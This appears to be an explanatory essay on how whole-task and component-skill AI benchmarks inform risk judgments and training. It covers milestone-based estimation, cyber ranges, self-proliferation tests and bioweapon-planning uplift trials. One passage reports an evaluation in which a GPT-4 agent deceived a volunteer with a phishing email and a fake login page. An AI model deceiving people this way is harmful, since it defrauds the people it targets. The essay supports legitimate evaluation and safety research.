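# Whole-task tests and component-skill tests of AI: what each says about risk and what each gives developers to train on

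## The two kinds of test and the claim about them

AI companies, governments and independent researchers test what language models can do. Some tests cover a whole job, such as producing a working piece of software from a request. Others check a single ability that the job needs, such as writing one function correctly. Regulators and safety teams use the scores to judge how dangerous a system could become, or how much paid work it could take over. Developers use them to find a model's weaknesses and train it to do better. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies on the shortcomings of AI benchmarks and observed that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development and play a growing role in regulation.

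This double use is awkward for funders. A funder worried about AI-assisted attacks might commission a benchmark to warn the public and later discover that developers have used it as training material. One argument is that funders can avoid this by paying for tests of whole tasks, because these inform judgments about risk, whereas tests of isolated skills give developers something to train on directly.

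### Benchmarks, agents, graders and reinforcement learning

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring method, which researchers reuse to compare systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also describes a benchmark as a framework that a research community shares, and notes that benchmarking has historically gone together with maximizing capability.

Most early benchmarks for language models were sets of questions with known answers, but an agent can do more than answer questions. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, defined an agent in 2023 as a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model selects, reports the results back to it and keeps a record of what has happened. A chatbot can draft a short script, while an agent can also run it, read the error message, search the web for the cause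 and try again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, notes that a test of an agent measures the model and the surrounding program together, so a better program can raise the score of an unchanged model.

The grader scores each attempt at a task. It can be code that checks the result, a second model that follows a rubric, or a human expert. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can reject a good answer that its author did not foresee. Human experts catch what code misses, but they are slow and expensive. Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout, and the pass rate is the share of rollouts that the grader accepts.

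In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored better. Suppose a model tries one task eight times and passes twice, scoring 1 for each pass and 0 for each fail. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Methods that compare attempts this way make the choices in the two successes more likely and the choices in the six failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

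A task, a setting to act in and a grader can together serve as a training environment or a benchmark. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They report that developers can use the same environment and task for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or to produce worked examples for a model to imitate.

### From one function to a finished job

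A whole-task test, or end-to-end test, requires the system to complete a realistic task from start to finish, working out the steps and linking them itself. A component-skill test checks one ability needed for a larger task.

Coding benchmarks include both kinds of test. In HumanEval, an early benchmark, a model must write short Python functions from written descriptions, and tests check each function. In Terminal-Bench, an agent must complete jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source code or training a machine-learning model. The agent gets no list of steps, so it has to notice which tools are missing, install them, work out what went wrong and decide what to do next.

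In biology, LAB-Bench tests skills such as designing laboratory protocols and reasoning about tables and figures. A whole-task test might ask an agent to produce a bacterial strain that makes a particular harmless protein, give it a budget and a human technician to instruct, and score only the finished strain. An agent could answer every protocol question correctly and still fail this test, perhaps because it did not recognize a contaminated culture or kept repeating an experiment that could not work.

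Many tests lie between these ends. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug report and the code it refers to. The agent must find and repair the fault, but a person has already noticed and described the problem. Evaluators can also test more or less of a single task. In one early test, an agent built on GPT-4 had to deceive a volunteer with a fraudulent email. The agent researched its target, wrote a reasonable message and produced an unconvincing copy of a login page. Each of those steps could be a separate test. An evaluator could also start the agent with half the work complete, or let a human help and count how often the agent needed help.

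Whether a test counts as "whole" depends on the larger task one has in mind. Cybench is a set of multi-step hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days. It is a whole-task test compared with a quiz about computer security, but it measures only a precursor to discovering a previously unknown flaw in well-defended software. A task can also be complete without being important. WebArena, a benchmark of web errands, includes the instruction to cancel a certain order. An agent that does so completes a realistic task, but its success is little evidence about the economy or catastrophe. The argument for whole tasks is about consequential ones, meaning tasks whose completion by an AI would matter greatly for the economy or for catastrophe.

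### The claim about risk

The view that whole tasks inform judgments about risk comes from a call for proposals that Open Philanthropy opened in November 2023, seeking benchmarks of agents on consequential real-world tasks. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, drafted most of the text. At the time, some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. Existing benchmarks did little to resolve this disagreement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, experts who were sceptical of AI risk and experts who were worried about it made the same predictions about scores on question sets such as MATH and MMLU, but still disagreed about the risk. There was no agreement on how agent tests set in games related to real life. The realistic agent tests consisted mostly of errands, and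 even a perfect score on those would not show how close an agent was to doing anything larger.

Open Philanthropy looked for three properties, which it called the three Cs. One was construct validity, which is how far a score reflects the real-world ability the test is meant to measure. Proposals built on tasks from an actual profession were the most likely to be funded, while those built on games had to meet a higher standard. Another was that the hardest tasks be consequential. The most extreme example in the call for proposals was a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. In practice, the funder wanted at least one task that would take a human expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more.

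The last of the three was a continuous scale. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%. Such jumps give little advance warning, so Open Philanthropy wanted scores that would rise gradually. It suggested partial credit, tasks with an open-ended measure of performance, and a graded series of easier tasks modelled on the steps of the hard ones. Those easier tasks would test component skills, so even this call had a place for component-skill tests.

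To get these properties, Open Philanthropy would accept tasks that took hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run, human graders using their judgment, and results that varied from run to run. It would also accept a suite of ten or twenty tasks, far fewer than WebArena's 812. It hoped that a high score on such a suite would make a sceptic more open to the possibility of extreme risk, and that a low score would reassure a worried expert for the time being. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra recalled pressing applicants to make their tasks much harder and more realistic, even when they thought the tasks were hard enough. The call for proposals led to $25 million in grants.

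Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, issued a second call in 2025, offering between $200,000 and $5 million per grant. This call focused more narrowly on global catastrophic risk and asked for stronger evidence. The funder said evaluations should ideally be able to rule in a risk, meaning that a strong enough score would be compelling evidence that a system can cause serious harm. Ruling out a risk means showing that a system cannot cause such harm. The funder preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors. For example, it favored a test of attacking computer systems over a test of coding proficiency, and a test of the main bottlenecks in an attack over both. It asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

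In its 2025 call, the funder said that tests of discrete subtasks often help to distinguish between weak systems. But it wanted a high score to require the model to identify the necessary subtasks, work out how they relate and chain them together without supervision. The funder also favoured tasks that are critical bottlenecks in a path to catastrophe. A bottleneck may be a single step, so the preference for whole tasks was not absolute.

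These criteria and the reasoning behind them come from a funder, and they don't show that whole-task results have changed anyone's mind. The reasoning is sound, but it addresses only one uncertainty. If an agent has done the whole job, the observer no longer has to guess whether it could combine the parts, but still has to guess about other things. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the same model can create very different levels of risk in the hands of a novice and in those of a state-led programme that may already have some of the resources it needs. A test of dangerous capability should therefore examine how the model's performance changes a credible route to harm. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra, too, now wants more than benchmarks, because she regards them as clean and contained while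 the real world is messy. She would look to measured productivity and controlled trials before sounding an alarm.

### The claim about training

The other claim, that component tests give developers training targets while whole-task tests mostly do not, seems to have no comparable source. In both calls, the funder based its argument on how informative a test is. It did not say in either that whole tasks are harder to train on, and some of what it did say suggests otherwise. In the 2023 call, it acknowledged a plausible argument that building "such benchmarks", meaning the demanding agent suites it was about to fund, could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but it judged the benefits larger. In *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for a webinar about the call, the presenter suggested that not releasing a benchmark would reduce the risk in some cases. In the 2025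 call, the funder invited guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets, which it would have had less reason to do if it thought whole-task tests could not be used that way.

Paul Christiano, whose research organization ran some of the earliest agent tests, did not draw the distinction either. His 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* defends publishing agent tasks, test frameworks and results, and treats them all alike.

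The closest source for the claim is a remark by Jonathan Uesato. Before opening the 2023 call, Cotra surveyed people who worked on reducing AI risk about whether funding such measurements would do more harm than good. Uesato thought the work was worthwhile, and he was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, in part because they are less directly aligned with advancing AI's overall capabilities. He was comparing tests by subject matter, not by whether they use whole tasks or component skills. A quiz on laboratory techniques that a weapon-maker would need tests component skills of a dangerous capability, while running an online shop for a month is a whole task with nothing especially dangerous about it. Listwan (2025) makes much the same distinction as Uesato in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, arguing that companies optimize against benchmarks of mathematics,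 programming and reasoning because those abilities are easy to measure and to sell.

A commenter in the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* comes closer in wording. They remembered someone defending a benchmark as good for evaluating a capability but of limited use for training it, because the task covered only a small fraction of the domain. This is hearsay, and limited coverage would count against a narrow component test at least as much as against a whole task.

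The claim about training therefore has to rest on argument, and there is a reasonable one. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. A question with a fixed answer costs almost nothing to grade, and its author can write thousands more like it. The suites that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund have few tasks, and each is expensive to run. At $500 a run, 64 attempts at each of twenty tasks would cost $640,000, and the developer would have gone through the suite only once. With so few tasks, the model might also learn those twenty and little else. If the model always fails a task, the training program has no successful attempt to favour. And when an attempt runs to hundreds of actions but gets a single verdict, the developer can't tell from the verdict which action was the mistake, whereas a low score on a component test shows which skill to work on.

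Most of these reasons, though, concern price, number, grading and difficulty, and a whole task need not be expensive, rare, graded by hand or too hard for a model to make any progress. A program can check whether a kernel has compiled, for example. Funders and evaluators like partial credit and graded series of easier tasks because they make scores more informative, and both also give a model in training some successes to learn from. Anthropic describes capability tests in general, including Terminal-Bench's long tasks, as giving teams a target to improve towards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of how developers respond to benchmarks, assumes that developers can train for both kinds of test, using code-specific data and reinforcement learning on correctness for HumanEval, and reinforcement learning on whole sequences of actions for SWE-bench. Barber and Denain's first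 example in explaining training environments to newcomers is a code repository with a bug to fix, modelled on SWE-bench Verified.

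## Working out from component scores whether a model can do the whole task

If component scores showed how well a model would do on a whole task, funders would have little reason to pay for whole-task tests. The simplest way to estimate whole-task performance is to multiply the component scores. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a failure at any step ruins the task. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, the model completes the task with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

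Now suppose the model notices each failure and tries that step once more. It fails a step only when both tries fail, so each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 90% of the time. A component test that allows one try per step gives 90% in both cases, so an evaluator who sees only those scores can't tell a model that usually fails the job from one that usually finishes it.

Small differences in per-step success rates also grow when the rates are multiplied. If a task has ten steps and each has an 80% success rate, multiplying gives 11% for the whole task. At 95% per step, the result is 60%. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that a slight fall in an agent's error rate can therefore produce a steep rise in whole-task success, which may look like a new capability appearing suddenly.

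How much a retry helps depends on how much progress a failure erases. A programmer whose code doesn't compile loses none, while an intruder who sets off an alarm may have to start again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics for both cases. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a 5% chance of success, and an agent can try single steps twenty times in total. If it keeps its progress after each failure, it needs any four successes, and its chance of finishing is about 1.6%. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance is about 0.01%.

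### Shared failures, missing steps and linking

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. Suppose the model misunderstands the goal in one run out of ten and then fails all ten steps, but makes no other mistakes. Each step has a success rate of 90%, and so does the whole task. At the other extreme, each step fails in a different tenth of the runs, so every run contains a failure and the model never completes the task. Ten scores of 90% are therefore compatible with any whole-task success rate from zero to 90%, even without considering retries.

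The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the model completes the first step by the conditional probability that it completes the second given that it has completed the first, and so on. An ordinary component test doesn't supply these conditional probabilities, because the model starts each question from a position that the tester has prepared, whereas in the whole task it starts from the results of its own earlier work. For example, if the model has written a program that passes its tests but is badly organized, every later change can be harder.

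The list of steps may also be incomplete. If the ten-step task has an eleventh step that nobody tested, and the model manages it half the time, the estimate of 35% should have been 17%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an analysis of an Anthropic model released in 2026, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can build an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a weakness. An attacker also has to find the weakness, so the index could rise a long way without a matching rise in the ability to carry out an attack. A list can also include steps that aren't needed, if an agent can reach the goal by another route.

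Component tests also leave out the work of linking the steps, because each question specifies what the model has to do. An evaluator could treat linking as one more factor in the multiplication, but would struggle to measure it separately, because any test of linking has to include several steps.

### What failures and successes prove

Component tests support firmer conclusions when the model fails than when it passes. A model can't complete a task more often than it completes the hardest step the task requires. If it manages that step 2% of the time, even with all the retries it would have in practice, its success rate on the whole task is at most 2%. The evaluator can set this limit without knowing about the other steps or how their failures are related.

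It is hard to show that a step is necessary. An agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA might pay a person to solve it, and one that can't write a piece of software might find a finished copy online. A low score on one component supports the conclusion that a model can't do the whole task only if the evaluator has considered such alternatives.

Component tests also allow much larger samples because they cost less to run. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one HumanEval problem cost about $0.004 and one SWE-bench Verified task about $1.19. An evaluator could therefore run roughly 300 of the short coding problems for the price of one bug repair. Some other tasks cost far more than those in SWE-bench, at hundreds of dollars a run.

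High costs keep samples small, and a few failures can't rule out a substantial pass rate. Suppose an agent attempts a task twenty times and never succeeds. If its true pass rate were 14%, it would fail all twenty attempts about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the pass rate is no higher than about 14%. Someone who ran an agent with that pass rate ten times would have a 78% chance of at least one success. To lower the limit to 1%, the evaluator would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost almost $150,000 at $500 a run.

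One success proves much more, because it shows that the agent can do the task under the conditions of the test. The pass rate remains uncertain, though. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes results from the UK AI Security Institute's two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed one range in six of ten attempts (95% confidence interval about 26% to 88%) and the other in three of ten (about 7% to 65%). According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 166 of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures, typically without stating the uncertainty.

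A test suite can also have too few tasks. The evaluation organization METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, those estimates became unstable above 16 hours, where METR had few tasks, so METR gave no precise figure for Mythos Preview. METR responded by working on longer tasks.

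So whole-task tests are most advantageous for judging risk when the model succeeds. When it fails, a well-chosen component test may be more informative than a few expensive attempts at the whole task.

### Starting the agent partway through

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to estimate success rates too low for ordinary whole-task tests to detect. They were testing for dangerous capabilities, including self-proliferation (for example, an AI system setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources). They divided each task into milestones, ran the agent from the start of each one with the earlier work already done, and multiplied the success rates. Those rates were closer than scores on unrelated questions would be to the conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of completing each milestone given success on the earlier ones.

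Estimating success from milestones can be much more precise than testing the whole task directly. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task 1% of the time. After 100 attempts at the whole task, the typical error in the estimate is about one percentage point, as large as the success rate itself. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the error is about 0.4 points. Højmark and colleagues proved that the milestone estimate never varies more than the direct one when each milestone gets as many samples as the whole task.

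On a task called "Implement paper", two Gemini models each failed all ten unaided attempts at every one of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that the DeepMind researchers used these failures to calculate an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial. Forty failures at the whole task would have given a limit of about 9% by the same statistical method. The calculated limit is much lower because it assumes that the agent would have to pass all four milestones, one after another.

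That limit applies to a single trial, and a determined user could keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures to calculate how many tries at single milestones the agent could make with the total chance of success staying below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is 169 by a formula and 185 by a more exact computer-assisted proof, but it drops to 10 if the agent keeps its progress. These figures also depend on the agent doing no better at a milestone in real use than it did from the prepared state, which the test does not check.

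Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so they could compare its estimates with actual success rates. The tasks involved running code, searching through files and solving logic or arithmetic problems. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and sampled each milestone 100 times, starting from states the agent had reached in successful runs.

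The milestone method worked well when a run counted as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. The actual success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one task. But usually only the final answer matters, and when any run that ended with the right one counted as a success, the actual rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks. The estimate was too low for all ten.

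| Task | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate quantities of freon under various conditions | 56% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 0.4% | 79% |
| Work out who gave no present in a gift exchange | 32% | 1.7% | 48% |
| Debug a script and use its output in a calculation | 36% | 5.0% | 40% |
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |

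The agents sometimes found the right answer without reaching the prescribed milestones. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a strict sequence of steps, which should favour the method, and they expected larger errors on tasks such as debugging a big codebase, where an agent can start in several places. In a safety test, an underestimate is more worrying than an overestimate because it makes a dangerous system look harmless.

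The estimate could also be too high, because the DeepMind researchers started the agent from human-written solutions to the earlier milestones, which may be tidier than anything the agent would have produced. Højmark and colleagues started their agent from its own successful work, so their results don't show how large this effect might be.

The expert-help estimates in the table come from DeepMind's method for tasks that the agent failed even with milestones. At each step the model proposes several possible actions, and a program ranks them from most to least likely according to the model's probabilities. A human expert takes the first one that looks useful. If the expert chooses the proposal in position *i*, the method assigns that step a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is one half for the first proposal, one sixth for the second, and one twelfth for the third. Multiplying the step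 probabilities gives the estimate for the whole task.

Even when the first proposal is always right, each step halves the estimate. A ten-step task that the model would complete every time without help gets an estimate of one in 1,024. In the experiments, these estimates had little relation to actual success rates. A different formula would not fully solve the problem, because adding trivial steps to an easy task increases the help counted without making the task much harder. The procedure can still uncover rare behaviour and show where an agent gets stuck.

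DeepMind's researchers used a third approach, based on a single worked solution. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a forum post on the same evaluations, notes that this gives only a lower bound, possibly many orders of magnitude below the true success rate, because it leaves out every other way of solving the task.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Judging risk also requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has tried to calculate this for cybercrime. It began with a pilot on one step of an attack, creating and installing malicious software. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench exercises that had taken the fastest human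 teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each exercise, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at the step if that exercise were the hardest its language model could solve.

The researchers set the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% with the models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve everything in Cybench. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

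SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To get the chance that an attempt succeeds, it divides the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplies the chances of success at each step.

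Their questions dealt with some of the problems described above. The experts estimated the chance of success at each step on the assumption that the attacker had completed the previous one. If an attack used the same method several times, they gave one probability for all the uses together. But they still had to judge how a benchmark score related to success at a step. The study used only two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of real software vulnerabilities). Neither tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, so the experts had to extrapolate from a model's hacking skills.

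Nine experts completed the process for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. It took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project. For the other scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Estimated damage with the best AI systems available in late 2025 rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage by top state groups and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers think the decreases arose partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. In the scenario that both the human experts and the language model assessed, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. Murray and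 colleagues present the numbers as illustrations and advise against using them for decisions.

Researchers have also built such models in other ways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a study in which researchers look for bottlenecks in cyberattacks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources. They then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Luca Righetti's bioterrorism model, which combines historical studies, expert judgment and forecasts.

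A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that so much decomposition was worthwhile. He thought experts would give better estimates if evaluators described the AI system and asked directly how much damage it would cause. An expert can consider, for instance, that profitable attacks attract more attackers and that heavy losses make companies improve their defences, whereas SaferAI's model treats its factors as independent and defences as fixed. He added that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they really disagree about the model, which the organizers chose.

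SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that people asked about total damage may be imagining different attacks. It cited older research in which detailed questions produced better estimates. Breaking the estimate into steps also shows where the risk comes from. In the small-company scenario, gaining higher access privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines on the network for attackers without AI, but moving between machines was the bigger obstacle for attackers using the AI systems of 2025. A funder who wanted to test the main bottleneck would therefore have had to change the test. The dispute about accuracy remains open because SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates with records of real attacks.

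### Predicting expensive tests from cheap ones

The best argument for component tests is that they may make these calculations unnecessary. If models that do well on one test usually do well on others, an evaluator can predict a whole-task score from questions that cost little to run, without knowing how the steps fit together.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found early evidence for a strong common factor. They collected many models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and looked for the single weighted combination that best accounted for the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 78% of the variation among base models, which have had only their initial training on text, and 71% among chat models. But the benchmarks were question sets on topics such as logic and common sense, and high correlations among them don't show that any of them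 predicts how an agent will do on a long task.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals listed as an open problem how reliably simple measures predict complex capabilities, and when a result on a cheap test should prompt an expensive one. *PACE*, by Song and colleagues, addresses much the same question. It uses scores from 14 recent models on 19 inexpensive benchmarks and on four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools and web browsing. For each agent benchmark, a program selected the 100 questions from the inexpensive benchmarks that best predicted the scores. The researchers left out one model at a time, used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the prediction, then predicted the missing model's score.

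The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. The rank correlation averaged 0.81, where 1 means the predicted order of the models is exactly right and 0 means it has no relation to the real order. The method picked the better of two models about 84% of the time. Getting the same accuracy by running a random sample of the agent tasks cost roughly 100 times as much.

This is good evidence that cheap tests can replace expensive ones for comparing similar models. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was weaker, at 0.67, perhaps because the models' scores were close together. Without a statistical step that allows for chance variation in the agent scores, the correlation fell to 0.39. Fourteen models is also a small sample for choosing 100 questions out of tens of thousands.

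SWE-bench Verified consists of written bug reports and code, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on it tested image understanding and only seven tested code generation. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, so those questions did little to separate them. Visual puzzles separated the stronger models from the weaker ones, even though fixing bugs doesn't require solving such puzzles.

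The method therefore predicts whole-task scores without measuring the components of the task. It depends on models that are better at one ability also tending to be better at others. That pattern might not hold if a developer trained a model heavily on visual puzzles or built a specialist coding model that couldn't interpret images. Song and colleagues warn that errors may be larger for models designed or trained differently, and recommend updating the set of reference models regularly. They suggest using the cheap questions to decide which models to test in full.

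Updating the reference set requires rerunning the agent benchmarks. The method also needs whole-task scores that differ between models. If every model so far has failed a dangerous task, all the scores are zero, and evaluators can't use them to learn which component-skill questions would predict the first success.

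## What whole-task tests of dangerous abilities have added to risk decisions

Evaluators have given models both kinds of test in biology and cybersecurity, and companies and officials have then had to decide how to respond to the results. Evaluators cannot let anyone complete the dangerous task, so even whole-task tests use substitutes. In biology, the substitute is usually an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. The task may be writing a plan or doing laboratory work with a harmless organism. In cybersecurity, evaluators build a small network and let the model attack it.

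### Biology questions

The two component tests that appear most often in this debate are LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). LAB-Bench has multiple-choice questions about research skills. The VCT, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, has questions about problems in virology experiments, with both text and images. In its hardest version, a model must select every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%.

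In an early government use of such tests, the British and American AI institutes ran LAB-Bench and the hacking exercises in Cybench on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, according to Coefficient Giving. As long as models did worse than experts, the tests were an easy source of reassurance, since a model that can't answer questions an expert can is unlikely to replace the expert.

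Benchmark scores gave some reassurance about risk while models scored below experts. That changed in early 2025. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. He concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to judge risk. A score above the experts' doesn't show that the model can help anyone make anything.

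Harder questions give scores some room to rise again. In *LABBench2* (2026), models had to write their own answers and often had to find or open the relevant material first. Their accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, so the older scores depended a good deal on the format. But harder questions still don't show whether a person could use the answers.

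### The safeguard decision of May 2025

Anthropic ties its safeguards to capability thresholds. In 2025 its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The policy also required these protections for any model that the company had not yet established was far enough below that threshold.

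Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran component tests and a trial in which people wrote plans. The trial showed a difference between the new model and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company had released under its ordinary protections, but the component tests showed almost none.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | above experts | above experts | above experts |
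| Weapons-knowledge questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Score with the model divided by score without it | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had either Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% (±13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (±11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (±13). Every participant made at least one critical error.

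Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and one of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. The margins of error support that caution, because the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 if the two averages were at opposite ends of their stated ranges.

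The trial was also better suited to ruling out a risk than to establishing one. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect scores for everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 75 percentage points. That ratio was too low for Anthropic's high-risk zone, and the gain fell short of the alternative threshold of 80 points. The trial could have placed the model in that zone only if the control group had done worse.

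Other evidence supported the trial's findings. On two long virology tasks, in which an agent had to design a workflow and laboratory protocols, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, against 0.55 and 0.64 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic treated scores above 0.80 as evidence for the dangerous capability and below 0.50 as evidence against it. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and reported substantially more risk in some parts of the process. On LAB-Bench, Anthropic's threshold required human-level performance in all four categories it used. Opus 4 reached that level in three but fell well short in reading figures.

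Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It added classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content, and it paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data, to make the model harder to steal.

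Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and concluded that the available tests did not strongly support the view that language models let amateurs build biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stronger protections, because the tests made such a risk plausible. That seems right, because Anthropic's policy required good evidence of safety to keep the weaker protections, and after the trial the company had none.

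### A trial in a real laboratory

A written plan leaves out the laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company saw no uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many had assumed. The sample was too small to settle either point. The pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was also small. Anthropic then helped fund a much larger trial through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

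The research organization Active Site ran that trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

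The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

However, the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people finished than they expected. They calculated afterwards that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to about 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

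AI help looked more useful in the intermediate results. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis of all the tasks combined and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

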